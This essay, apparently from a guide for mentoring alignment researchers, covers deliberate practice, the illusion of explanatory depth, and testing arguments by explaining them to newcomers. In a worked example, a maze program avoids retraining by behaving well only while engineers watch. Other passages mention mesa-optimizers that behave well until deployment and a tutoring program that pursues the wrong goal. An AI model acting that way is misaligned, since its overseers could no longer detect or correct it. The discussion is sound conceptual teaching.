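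A mentor mainly needs to know whether practice will improve a mentee, and the dispute is partly about something else. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can improve an individual enormously, and question only whether it explains why some people end up better than others. Suppose Ana finds the flaw in 2 out of 10 proposals, practises for 50 hours, and then finds it in 5 out of 10. Ben starts at 6, practises for 20 hours, and reaches 9. Practice helped both, but Ana is still worse despite practising more. *A theory of the skill-performance relationship* objects to comparing percentages for practice and talent at all, because someone with no ability gains nothing from practice however large its percentage is. If Flynn was right that disentanglement takes a rare aptitude, the same hours of training could help one mentee a lot and another hardly at all.

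The figure for professions looks the most discouraging for research, but it comes from only seven results and 321 people. As *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* notes, these "professionals" included insurance agents and football referees. Macnamara and colleagues' findings on predictability may be more relevant. Practice explained 24% of the variation in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. They count an activity as unpredictable if the situation can change while the person is acting, or if a great many actions are possible. The concept of agency doesn't change while a researcher thinks about it, but there are an enormous number of things the researcher could try next.

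### Three tasks checked against the conditions

"Deconfusion" covers tasks that differ greatly in how well they suit deliberate practice. The table compares giving a concrete example of an abstract sentence, breaking a proposal, and inventing a new concept. It omits the ability to work alone because a mentee can attempt all three without help. The last row adds Kahneman and Klein's condition.

| Condition | Giving an example | Breaking a proposal | Inventing a concept |
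|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Suitable difficulty | Easy to adjust | Roughly adjustable | Unknown in advance |
| Prompt, useful feedback | Yes | Yes for a flaw found, poor otherwise | Only on parts of the work |
| Repetition | About 30 an hour | About 50 in ten weeks | Perhaps 20 in a career |
| Teacher who knows how people learn it | Partly | Partly | No |
| Regularities one can learn | Yes | In the proposals, perhaps not in real systems | Unclear |

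**Giving an example** meets the conditions almost as well as batting practice does. The goal is clear, and a mentor can make the task harder by picking an abstract from a less familiar field. A partner who asks "Who? Where?" gives feedback within seconds, and at two minutes per sentence a mentee makes 30 attempts in an hour. The partner can tell whether an example is concrete but not always whether it fits the sentence. If neither of them knows the field, they have to read on to find out. The need for a teacher is only partly met, because Wentworth had been running the exercise for just a year or two when he described it, whereas violin teachers have had centuries to find out what works.

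**Breaking a proposal** also has a clear goal. A mentor could start with proposals whose flaws most people spot quickly, but would first have to find out which those are, since Ngo's difficulty ratings are guesses. At five proposals a week, a mentee could try 50 in a ten-week programme. If the mentee finds a case that contradicts a definition, both of them can check it immediately, but if the mentee finds nothing, the mentor can tell whether the proposal is sound or the mentee missed something only when the proposal has a known flaw. Even then, a mentee who finds a different flaw from the published one may have done better than the mentor expected.

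Proposals have regularities, because mistakes such as wireheading and shell games keep recurring, and an experienced mentor can teach mentees to look for them. It is harder to learn whether those mistakes would ruin a real, highly capable system. Turner and Demski could argue about the diamond-seeking network for so long because neither had such a network to examine.

**Inventing a concept** meets hardly any of the conditions. A violin student can imagine the right sound before being able to produce it, but someone who could already imagine the right concept of agency would have little left to do. Nobody could have told a mathematician in 1700 how hard infinity would be to understand. A new definition provides some early feedback, since it may fail on an old case or make a theorem provable, but it can take decades to find out whether a concept was worth having. If each serious attempt takes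 two years, a forty-year career allows only 20 attempts.

A teacher can't make up for this by knowing the answer. Ericsson and colleagues treat innovation as a separate, later phase, in which people "go beyond the knowledge of their teachers". They expect it to follow about ten years of preparation, so on their account deliberate practice helps people reach the point where innovation becomes possible. Their conditions don't cover how people get any further.

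Research on very high achievers suggests that breadth may matter at this stage. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers. German Nobel laureates in the sciences had studied or worked in more fields, and had taken longer to become full professors, than winners of the country's highest national science award who had not won a Nobel Prize. A study of 911 operas in the same review found that operas did better if their composers had already written music in many genres, and worse if their composers had mostly written the same type of opera.

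These are correlations among people who were already exceptional, and most of them had also practised their own subject a great deal. The correlations don't show that a mentee who takes up biology will form better concepts. Hambrick and Macnamara, who co-wrote the review, are Ericsson's main critics, though most of the data come from other people's research. Still, the results are a reason to hesitate before filling a mentee's year with counterexample drills, especially since mentors like drills because they are easy to run and score.

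### Substitutes for missing feedback

Mentors can get faster feedback by practising on something other than the open problem. Each substitute leaves out part of the real task.

**Confusions that somebody has since resolved**, such as those about infinity and heat, come closest to the real task. For heat, a mentor can tell the mentee that mixing a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram at 0 °C gives two kilograms at 40 °C, but that replacing the cold water with a kilogram of ice at 0 °C gives two kilograms of water at about 0 °C. The mentee then tries to explain where the heat went. Joseph Black answered this in the eighteenth century by separating how hot something is from how much heat it has taken in. Melting the ice uses up all the heat that the hot water gives off, without making anything warmer.

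The mentor can test the mentee's new concept on a case the mentee hasn't seen, such as a kilogram of copper at 80 °C dropped into a kilogram of water at 0 °C. A mentee who has decided only that "ice is special" will predict 40 °C. One who has separated heat from temperature will ask how much heat copper gives off for each degree it cools. Copper gives off about a tenth as much as water does, so both end up at about 7 °C.

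This exercise trains people to split one muddled concept into two and then use them to make predictions. But most mentees learned about heat at school, so a mentor needs more obscure examples. The mentor may also mark down a good answer because it differs from the one that was eventually accepted. And the mentee gets no practice at choosing which confusion to work on.

Puzzles with known answers are easier to find. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, proposed building a training method around quick feedback to help people get better at noticing which ways of thinking work. When he wrote the post, he had tried the method for a couple of weeks and thought it was too early to tell whether it worked, but he planned to find out quickly and give up if it didn't.

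Arnold has also used puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book by Lewis Carroll Epstein about everyday physical situations. In a classic puzzle of this type, someone in a boat on a small pond throws a rock overboard. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? Suppose the rock weighs 30 kilograms and has a volume of 10 litres. In the boat, it pushes aside its own weight in water, or 30 litres. On the bottom, it pushes aside only its volume, 10 litres, so the level falls.

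The puzzle includes a small piece of deconfusion, because "how much water the rock pushes aside" means something different in each situation. If solvers write down how confident they are before checking, they also learn whether their feeling of having understood is reliable. The solution alone teaches them only about buoyancy, so to learn about strategies they also need to ask what would have got them to the answer sooner. But the question is already clear, as it was for Schoenfeld's students, so someone could become excellent at these puzzles and still not know how to proceed when nobody has stated the question.

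Forecasts let a mentee practise on live research. Before a meeting, the mentee might give a 70% chance that a colleague will find a counterexample to their definition within an hour. If they make ten such forecasts and the colleague finds one every time, they have been overrating their definitions. A mentee can also forecast whether a proof will work or what a small experiment will show.

Forecasting trains people to judge how far to trust their own ideas, and it forces them to turn vague claims into ones they can check. "Most AI systems will be agents by 2030" is useless as a forecast until someone defines "agent". But a mentee may pick whatever definition is easiest to check, such as whether companies call their products agents, and avoid the confusion instead of clearing it up. Forecasting a mentor's objections, as Barnett learned to do with Soares, may only reward a mentee for learning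 the mentor's opinions.

### AI models as sparring partners

AI models could provide much of the repetition that a busy mentor can't. According to *Deliberate practice in the age of artificial intelligence*, AI tools can support particular parts of deliberate practice in music but don't replace the whole process. It makes sense to use them in the same limited way for deconfusion.

A model seems best suited to the role of the annoying partner. Human partners tend to be too polite, but a mentee can use a model at any time of day and instruct it to be as demanding as they like. If the model occasionally misjudges an example, the mentee loses a minute or two. A model is harder to use as a facilitator, because one trained on the literature may supply a textbook phrase just as readily as the well-read human facilitator did.

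When a model acts as Breaker, the value of its feedback depends on what the mentee can check. The mentee can do the arithmetic to check a claim that, under the first formula for the party, ten Friday invitations score worse than a split between Friday and Saturday. Software can check every step of a formal proof. But no calculation can settle an objection that a definition of agency "misses what people are worried about", so the mentee has to judge it with the same understanding they were hoping to improve. A model that is good at finding proofs may not be good at this kind of judgement, and its objections can be wrong even when they are fluent.

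A mentor can test how reliable a model is before mentees depend on it, for example by collecting twenty arguments with a known flaw, repairing the flaw in ten of them, and asking the model which ones fail. A model that finds fault with all twenty has caught every flaw, but its criticism doesn't help the mentee distinguish good arguments from bad ones. The arguments need to be new, because a model trained on text about the bottle cap may just be repeating the verdict it was trained on. The mentor can also present the same definition in separate conversations, once as the mentee's own work and once as a rival's. If the verdict changes, the model's judgment depends on whose work it thinks it is assessing.

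Even reliable criticism from a model can undermine the exercise if it comes too early. A mentee who asks for counterexamples right after writing a definition may end up with a better definition, but misses the practice of searching for them. Spending twenty minutes looking for counterexamples alone before asking the model what they missed gives the mentee both practice and feedback.

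## Mistaking familiarity for understanding

A mentee who looks for counterexamples already suspects that a definition may be wrong. Often nothing prompts that suspicion, because being used to an idea feels much like understanding it. Psychologists have studied this mistake mostly with household objects.

### Rating a zipper, explaining it and rating it again

People think they can explain how something works until they try. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the "illusion of explanatory depth" in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They next wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these work, and later rated themselves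 again.

People use zippers for decades without needing to know how they work. Someone explaining one might write that the slider pushes the two rows of teeth together, which is true but doesn't explain why the teeth stay together after the slider has moved on, or why the same slider can part them. Each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other, and the teeth can hook or unhook only while the slider holds the two rows at an angle.

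Among the first participants, who were Yale students, ratings fell by about a point on the scale, and fell again when the students had to answer questions that depend on the mechanism. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance.

People judged much more accurately how well they knew national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so ordinary overconfidence doesn't explain the result. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as much smaller for facts and stories and absent for procedures. The illusion has replicated well for devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it in three preregistered studies with 607 people, and other researchers have found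 it in experts.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes:

- With a bicycle in front of us, we mistake what we can see for what we could recall.
- We learn what a car's brakes are for, and feel that we have also understood the brake lines and pads.
- An explanation has no obvious end point, so it is hard to test ourselves on one. Either you can name the capital of Peru or you can't.
- We seldom explain how things work, so we have few past failures to learn from.

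Later researchers added that people confuse their own knowledge with other people's. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes a study in which participants rated their understanding of invented phenomena higher if they were told that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easy to get.

Regression to the mean, a more deflating explanation, can't lower the average rating by itself unless the experimenters picked out things that people had rated highly. Unusually high first ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but unusually low ratings should rise for the same reason.

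### Explaining a zipper and losing confidence about snow

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. Those other ratings should have stayed the same if ratings fall because people find holes in their account of, say, a zipper. Wilson had participants explain six devices and re-rate both those and six others. Ratings for the unexplained devices fell even further, and part of the drop was still there a week later.

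People may lower their ratings of their own understanding without trying to explain anything. Wilson notes that in some of Meyers's experiments, the ratings of a control group that merely copied out an explanation also fell, though by less than those of people who wrote their own. In earlier work, people who only reflected carefully on whether they could explain something also lowered their ratings, again by less. As its title indicates, *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports a drop from framing the question in terms of mechanism.

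Part of the drop in confidence comes from people learning that they overrate themselves in general, or from using the rating scale more strictly. So if a mentor asks a mentee to explain "agent" and the mentee's confidence falls, the mentor can't conclude that the mentee has found what is wrong with their account of agents.

The drop does not reliably change what people believe either. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013), however, people asked to explain in detail how political policies would work then rated their own understanding lower and became more moderate in their views. Listing reasons for preferring a policy had neither effect.

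Later studies did not reproduce the change in people's views. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered close replications. Participants again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their positions were as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who articulated their understanding took more extreme positions. By analogy, a mentee could admit to not knowing how an AI system would acquire a goal and remain just as sure that it will.

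The difference between explaining and listing reasons is useful to a mentor. "Why do you think AI systems will have goals?" invites the mentee to defend the claim, and Ylikoski cites evidence that people who explain something come to think it more probable. "How does a system come to have a goal?" is more likely to reveal what the mentee can't explain.

### Knowing how to use "mesa-optimizer"

Nobody seems to have run the rating experiment on alignment researchers, so extending its results from can openers to alignment is an inference. Some of the causes should be stronger in alignment research and others weaker.

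*Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. A newcomer can soon learn which sentences the word belongs in: a mesa-optimizer may have a different objective from the one it was trained on, may behave well until deployment, and is a worry for powerful systems rather than for thermostats. Someone who knows this much has learned how to use the word, and can get through a conversation without an obvious mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. The same confusion can arise with "goal-directed", because a person who can say which systems other researchers call goal-directed may not be able to explain what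 makes them so.

Beliefs about objects are also easier to check than beliefs about concepts. Anyone who believes that a bicycle's chain drives both wheels can look at one. There is no superhuman AI system to look at, and when an experiment on an existing model contradicts a claim, whoever made it can often reply that it was about more capable models. This reply is sometimes right, which makes it harder to give up.

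Ylikoski argues that scientists are in a worse position than Keil's participants because they have no correct expert explanation to compare with their own. He also suspects that researchers who worked hard to master a theory mistake understanding the theory for understanding its subject. A mentee who has spent a month learning Markov decision processes can answer many questions about agents in the model, and may feel that they understand agency itself better. Ylikoski presents these ideas as hypotheses and cites little direct evidence for them.

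The illusion may be smaller among conceptual researchers because they explain their ideas far more often than most people explain everyday devices such as zippers. They also say openly that nobody understands agency, which ought to stop them from thinking they understand it just because experts do. That may not protect them much. Laypeople also recognise that nobody fully understands mental disorders, yet Wilson cites work showing that they overestimate their own understanding of them.

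Students can earn marks by repeating familiar phrases they don't understand. Yudkowsky's essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007) describes physics students who find that a metal plate next to a radiator is cool on the near side and warm on the far side. Asked why, a student suggests "heat conduction", but conduction would have made the near side warmer. The teacher had turned the plate around just before they came in. The student suggests conduction because similar phrases have satisfied physics teachers before, and Yudkowsky calls this guessing the password.

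A mentee who answers "because it's a mesa-optimizer" when asked why a network misbehaved may be doing the same thing as the physics students. The mentor can ask what the mentee would have expected to see if the network were not a mesa-optimizer. If the answer is "much the same", the term doesn't explain the misbehavior. The physics teacher knew about the plate, but an alignment mentor may also be mistaking the term for an explanation.

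### Asking "how exactly?"

Suppose a mentee says, "A capable enough AI will have its own goals, and it will defend them against us." Most people in the field would not question this. Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability that people show partly by saying what would have happened if things had been different. This suggests that a mentor could test the mentee's understanding by asking how the outcome would change under different conditions.

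The mentor asks the mentee to apply it to something simple, so the mentee chooses the maze program that learned to head for red things when its designers wanted it to head for doors. *How exactly would it defend its goal?* Suppose the engineers notice the mistake and retrain the program in mazes with blue doors. The program has a goal of a sort, but it continues to head for red things only until the training changes it, and does nothing to prevent the change.

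*What would you have to add?* The mentee suggests that the program would need to predict that the engineers will retrain it, and that afterwards it will leave red things alone.

Predicting all this isn't enough, because a program could do it and still choose its moves by a fixed rule, such as "turn towards the nearest red thing". Its predictions would then have no effect on what it does. The program also has to compare actions by their predicted results and choose the ones that lead to more red things.

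The retraining happens after the present maze, so a program that counts only the red things it reaches in this maze loses nothing by being retrained. It has a reason to resist only if it also counts the red things it would reach in future mazes.

*Could the program do anything about being retrained?* A program that can only move left, right, forward and back might have no way to interfere. But if the engineers retrain only programs that miss the blue doors, it could avoid retraining by heading for the doors while they are watching.

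The mentee can now make a more modest claim: "A system will often have a reason to avoid retraining if it predicts how retraining would change its later behaviour, chooses actions by their results, cares about results after the retraining, and can influence whether the retraining happens. I don't know how likely training is to produce such a system, or how I'd recognise one."

This version is longer and less quotable than the original. It also no longer uses the phrase "its own goals", which turned out to cover at least two things, a tendency to head for red and a standard for comparing futures. But other people can now disagree with a particular part of it. For example, someone might ask why the system would only "often" have a reason to avoid retraining, and the mentee could answer that retraining might make it better at reaching red things.

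The questions would have been less useful if the mentor had accepted answers that only sound like explanations, such as "It defends its goal because it's goal-directed," which says the same thing twice. Ylikoski lists circular reasoning and placeholder words among the ways scientists could deceive themselves, and notes that even rewriting an explanation as a deductive argument won't expose the placeholders.

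### When an AI model supplies the explanation

A mentee can now get a fluent answer to "how exactly?" from an AI model. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 85 participants at European universities to use a model to clarify an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those who used a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. People learned the most with a version that gave guided hints, without a proportional increase in frustration. A version built on "future-self explanations" took more work but brought people's confidence closest to their actual understanding.

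The study had only about 21 people for each of its four versions. It also compared only different ways of using a model, so it can't show whether a chatbot inflates people's confidence more than a good textbook would. It does suggest that a mentee should ask a model for the next question or a hint before asking for the explanation.

Explanations of AI systems can mislead in a similar way. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read "understandable" explanations of an AI system's decisions felt that they understood the system, but were poor at predicting what it would decide in new cases. *Irresponsible Counselors* itself argues, without measurements, that a model's neat chains of reasons and familiar examples make people less likely to check an answer elsewhere. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts, also without measurements,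 that the problem will grow because people may count as their own knowledge whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

### Lower confidence is not better understanding

A participant in the rating experiments who drops from 5 to 3 on zippers knows no more about zippers than before, so a fall in confidence shouldn't be treated as the goal. Zung, Tsui and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the IOED*, had people explain common devices and then study expert explanations. Ratings fell after the first step and rose after the second, and the lowered ratings were related to how people divided their study time. Doubt was useful there because it helped people decide what to read next. Someone who has just discovered that they can't explain agency has no expert explanation to turn to, and may stop there.

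Confidence can be useful even when it is partly mistaken. Ylikoski, following Keil, says the sense of understanding gives people the confidence to try things and helps them judge when they know enough to act. Keil (2010) observes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that professional scientists' understanding may also be full of gaps, and that science works anyway. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so people with gaps in their understanding are under an illusion only if they don't know about the gaps. Heck recommends using formal models to find them. Michael Faraday presumably couldn't have answered many "how exactly?" questions about electromagnetism that Maxwell later answered with his equations, but it would have been a loss if someone had talked Faraday out of his intuitions.

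It is also unclear how people react once they feel ignorant. In *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (2023), participants who had to explain a policy before hearing an argument against their view changed their minds less than those who didn't have to explain it. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports roughly the opposite, at least when the persuasion comes from experts. Mentors should want neither reaction, because a mentee who resists learns nothing from the questions, and one who defers will adopt the mentor's account without being able to produce another.

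A mentee who notices that the mentor approves of doubt may also learn to say "I'm deeply confused about what a goal is" at the right moments, just as they earlier learned to say "mesa-optimizer". The mentor can test whether the confusion is real by asking for two specific cases that it makes hard to classify.

A mentor can reduce the harm that questions can do by asking the mentee to restate the idea after each round, as in the maze example, so that the mentee always leaves with a claim and not just a refutation. If an idea is too undeveloped even for that, the mentee can label it a hunch, develop it for a week or two, and agree with the mentor on a day when the questions will start.

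## Explaining an argument to a newcomer as a test

A mentor who asks "how exactly?" already knows the standard arguments and may unconsciously fill in a step the mentee left out. An intelligent, curious friend who has never read about alignment can't fill in that step, so if the mentee explains the argument and the friend gets lost, the argument may be at fault.

The friend might notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, that an example doesn't fit the claim, or that a word has changed meaning. A change of meaning is especially hard to catch alone. Shimi lists it as a common form of confusion and calls it a "self motte-and-bailey", after the trick of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. People do this to themselves when they use one word in different senses for different points. He also lists having intuitions that cover only a few of the cases a concept should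 apply to. A newcomer can expose this by asking about a case the mentee never considered.

### A tutoring program and a swimming teacher

In an invented example, a mentee wants to explain to a newcomer, a swimming teacher, why a system selected for one goal may end up pursuing another. The mentee describes a company that tries out a thousand tutoring programs and keeps the one whose pupils get the highest marks. The company later discovers that this program had been setting easier tests.

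"You picked it for high marks, and it gets high marks," says the swimming teacher. "Where's the other goal?"

The mentee answers that the company wanted the pupils to learn. That is true, but the mentee has now used "selected for" to mean both what the company wanted and what it measured. The program did well on what the company measured, so the example illustrates a badly chosen measure, not the problem the mentee set out to explain. *Risks from Learned Optimization* separates the two problems, but a mentee could have read it carefully and still mixed them up here.

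The mentee tries again. This time the company writes the tests, and the marks measure learning well. One program sets the exercise it predicts will raise a pupil's marks the most. Another sets the exercise it predicts will keep the pupil working longest. During the trial, the exercises that keep pupils working longest also teach them the most, so the programs do equally well, and the company happens to keep the second. A year later the company adds some games, and the program sets them all day because they keep pupils occupied longer than the other exercises do.

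This example fits the claim, but the swimming teacher asks why the company ended up with the second program rather than the first. The mentee answers that there are far more wrong goals than right ones. The teacher then asks whether there were more of them in the thousand.

The mentee doesn't know. The company can only choose among programs that somebody has built, even if there are countless wrong goals. If 40 programs tie for first place and 10 of them have the wrong goal, picking one of the 40 at random gives a 25% chance of a bad choice. If 30 have the wrong goal, the chance is 75%. The mentee's argument shows that the company can't use the trial to tell the two sorts of program apart, but it gives no reason to expect one mixture over the other.

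The mentee can now say, "A trial can't separate two goals that do equally well in it. If the candidates include both, we may keep the wrong one and find out only when conditions change. How likely that is depends on what sort of candidates we get, and I don't know that for AI training." The swimming teacher's questions required no knowledge of AI. A colleague might have accepted "far more wrong goals than right ones" because the phrase is familiar.

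### What people learn by explaining

Nobody seems to have studied whether explaining an argument to a newcomer is a good test of a researcher's argument. Psychologists and education researchers have mostly asked whether explaining something helps the explainer learn it, though some of their results are relevant here.

In an early study of eight college students working through physics examples, the four who later solved more problems had given an average of 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the others. The four may simply have been better students, so Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, tested whether asking students to explain helps them learn. Fourteen eighth-graders read 101 sentences about blood circulation and explained each one aloud, while ten others read the text twice. The explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage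 points, compared with 22 for the rereaders. On the harder questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

The text had gaps that the pupils could fill by explaining. It said that the septum divides the heart into two sides, one pumping blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body, but it didn't say what the septum was for. One pupil worked out that it acts as a wall and stops the blood from mixing. When a pupil said something vague, such as "flowing through there", the experimenter asked "Flowing through what?", much as a good newcomer would.

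The explainers also spent longer on the text, an average of 2 hours 5 minutes compared with 1 hour 6 minutes, and the experimenter asked them what particular parts of the system were for. So the study can't separate the effect of explaining from the effects of the extra time and the questions.

Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 results on prompting people to explain things to themselves and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, enough to put an average explainer above about 71% of the comparison group. The effect varied by type of prompt, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023). Prompts to justify something for another person had an average effect of 0.43. Prompts to reflect on one's own understanding had an effect of only 0.19, though just three studies used them. The Psychologist suggests this is because people who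 talk about their own state of knowledge aren't connecting the ideas in the material. A newcomer should therefore ask "Why did the company keep that one?" rather than "Are you sure you understand this?"

Other reviews are more cautious. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on immediate tests. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) describes a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain helped some aspects of learning and harmed others.

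Fiorella (2013), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy*, ran four experiments to separate the effects of preparing to teach from the effects of teaching. People studied a lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in a siren's pitch as it passes. Some expected a test and others expected to teach, and some then recorded a lecture. On an immediate test, those who had prepared to teach scored higher than those who had prepared for a test, by 0.59 and 0.55 standard deviations in two experiments, and giving the lecture added nothing. A week later the benefit of preparing had disappeared, but people who had given the lecture scored 0.79 and 0.90 standard deviations higher than those who had only prepared it. Fiorella and Mayer (2014), in *Role of expectations and explanations in learning by teaching*, which seems to cover some of the same experiments, also found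 the greatest long-term learning among people who prepared to teach and then taught.

Keiichi Kobayashi's meta-analysis of 28 studies, *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching* (2018), gives smaller average effects of 0.35 for preparing to teach and 0.56 for preparing and then teaching. In a later analysis of 39 studies, Kobayashi (2024) found that teaching helped people who had studied expecting to teach (0.48) but not those who hadn't (−0.02). This is a reason to tell mentees in advance that they will have to explain an argument. They may rehearse a speech, but the listener can still test them with questions, since they can't rehearse every answer.

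### Questions, notes and jargon

A prepared speech can hide gaps in the speaker's understanding. In *Understanding Tutor Learning*, Roscoe and Chi reviewed research on students who tutor other students and called the tutors' own gains often "underwhelming". Many tutors only repeat or summarise the material, which the paper calls knowledge-telling. Fewer engage in knowledge-building, in which they check their understanding, connect the material to other things they know and repair what doesn't fit. The mentee who said "far more wrong goals than right ones" was knowledge-telling, while working out what the thousand candidates would have to contain was knowledge-building.

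*Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching* points out that tutors who don't monitor their own understanding may never discover the gaps in it. In that study, 60 undergraduates learned a scientific topic and taught it to a peer. According to Fiorella (2023), in *Learning by Teaching*, tutors did more knowledge-building when their students asked more conceptual questions. But learners rarely ask such questions. Graesser and Person explain that learners have difficulty noticing contradictions and missing information unless they already know a lot about the subject. A mentor should therefore give the newcomer a few questions in advance. Fiorella suggests "Can you provide a concrete example of X?" and "How would X apply in Y situation?"

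The evidence that a live listener improves learning is mixed. Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, calculated an average benefit of 0.84 for preparing and then teaching face to face, compared with 0.48 for indirect methods such as video, but the first figure comes from only four comparisons. Learning and the Brain's *"Teaching" Helps Students Learn* describes a study in which students who taught a camera explained the material more thoroughly than those who taught live peers, remembered more an hour later and felt less stress. These results are a good reason to choose a friendly newcomer, but a mentor who wants to test an argument still needs a listener who can ask questions, such as where the other goal is.

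Explaining without notes stops the mentee from reading out somebody else's reasoning. *The learning benefits of teaching* (Koh, Lee and Lim, 2018) argued that recalling the material may account for the whole benefit of teaching. *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective* (Jarrett, 2018) describes their experiment, in which 124 students studied the Doppler effect for ten minutes, expecting to teach it. Each then spent five minutes either teaching without notes, teaching word for word from a script, writing down what they remembered, or doing arithmetic. On a surprise test a week later, the students who had taught without notes beat the script readers by 0.57 standard deviations and the arithmetic group by 0.82. Those who had written down what they remembered did about as well as those who had taught without notes.

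But *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* (2022) notes that people who read out a script don't compose an explanation either, so the comparison removed both recall and composition. Several other studies also found explaining no better than recalling, but a few found it better by 0.36 to 1.10 standard deviations under certain conditions. According to the review, there were no known data on whether explainers learn more when the material is harder to recall. This weakens the case for banning notes from a learning exercise.

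Even if Koh and colleagues are right, a mentor of deconfusion isn't aiming for better recall. A mentee who has memorized a confused argument can present it without notes. Banning notes is therefore useful only if the mentee also has to answer questions that the memorized version doesn't answer.

No experiment seems to have tested a ban on jargon, but the tutoring example suggests why it would help. If the mentee had said that the program "was inner misaligned", the swimming teacher would have had to ask what that meant before asking anything about the argument, and might have been too polite to ask. A complete ban would go too far, since some technical terms save a lot of repetition. The mentee could use a term once the newcomer can apply it to a case the mentee hasn't mentioned.

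An AI model is a poor substitute for the newcomer. It has probably learned the standard argument and the jargon in training, so it may follow an explanation that leaves out many of the steps. Telling it to act ignorant doesn't remove that knowledge.

### When a newcomer is the wrong judge

The swimming teacher might easily have accepted the first version of the argument. The story of a program that sets easier tests to get higher marks is memorable, and someone who hears it may agree with whatever conclusion follows. A newcomer's agreement is therefore very weak evidence. If the newcomer can retell the argument and say what it implies about a new case, that is more informative, though people can also apply a false theory consistently.

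A newcomer also has little chance of detecting an error that the whole field shares. At ten, Soares asked a question about infinity that nobody could have answered properly in 1700. A teacher then could have replied that infinity isn't something you subtract, and a child could not have told whether this was an explanation or an excuse. If alignment researchers are all making the same mistake about goals, they have probably also learned the same answers to the obvious questions about it.

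The opposite problem is a newcomer who stays puzzled only because some background is missing. The swimming teacher might ask why the company doesn't just read the program to see what it is aiming at. If the puzzle disappears once the mentee explains that engineers often can't tell this from a trained network's numbers, nothing was wrong with the argument. But no fact about computers that the mentee could quickly supply would answer the question about which programs were in the thousand. The mentee can separate missing background from problems in the argument fairly well by supplying the missing facts and seeing which puzzles remain.

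People can also explain a confused idea clearly. An astrologer can explain without notes or jargon how Mars makes people bold, give examples, and answer questions about somebody born in March. Shimi separates distillation from deconfusion for a related reason: closing the gap between what the explainer and the listener know can leave both with the same muddled idea. The mentee's revised claim about the tutoring programs is an exception, because it divides one vague worry into two questions, one about what the trial can distinguish and one about what the candidates are like.

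### A procedure for mentors

1. The mentee picks an argument they consider finished and writes it down in a few sentences, with one example. The mentor gives them a day to prepare.
2. The mentor finds a friendly newcomer who is willing to interrupt, and suggests some questions: "What does that word mean here?", "Can you give me an example?", "How does that follow?" and "What if it were the other way round?" Unlike a facilitator, the newcomer needs no training.
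3. The mentee explains the argument aloud for about ten minutes, without notes or unexplained terms. Blank paper is fine, since Fiorella describes an experiment in which students who drew while explaining learned more than those who only explained. The mentor says nothing and writes down every point at which the newcomer gets stuck or the mentee changes a claim.
4. The newcomer retells the argument and applies it to a new case. The mentor then supplies any missing background and asks what is still puzzling.
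5. The mentee rewrites the argument, and someone who knows the field tries to refute it.

The mentor should go by what the mentee changed and not by how confident they feel, because explaining tends to lower people's confidence anyway.

| Outcome | What the mentor can conclude | What the mentor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer finds a gap and the mentee repairs it | The written argument was incomplete, and the mentee can improve it when prompted | Whether the new version is right, or whether the mentee would have found the gap alone |
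| The newcomer finds a gap and the mentee can't repair it | The mentee is missing a step | Whether anyone else in the field can supply it |
| The puzzle disappears once the newcomer learns a fact | The newcomer lacked background | Whether the mentee is confused |
| The newcomer agrees but can't apply the argument | The newcomer was persuaded without understanding it | Whether the argument or the explanation was at fault |
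| The newcomer applies the argument to a new case as the mentee would | The mentee can express the idea consistently in plain words | Whether the idea is true, or clear enough to do research with |

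## Observable signs that a mentee is less confused

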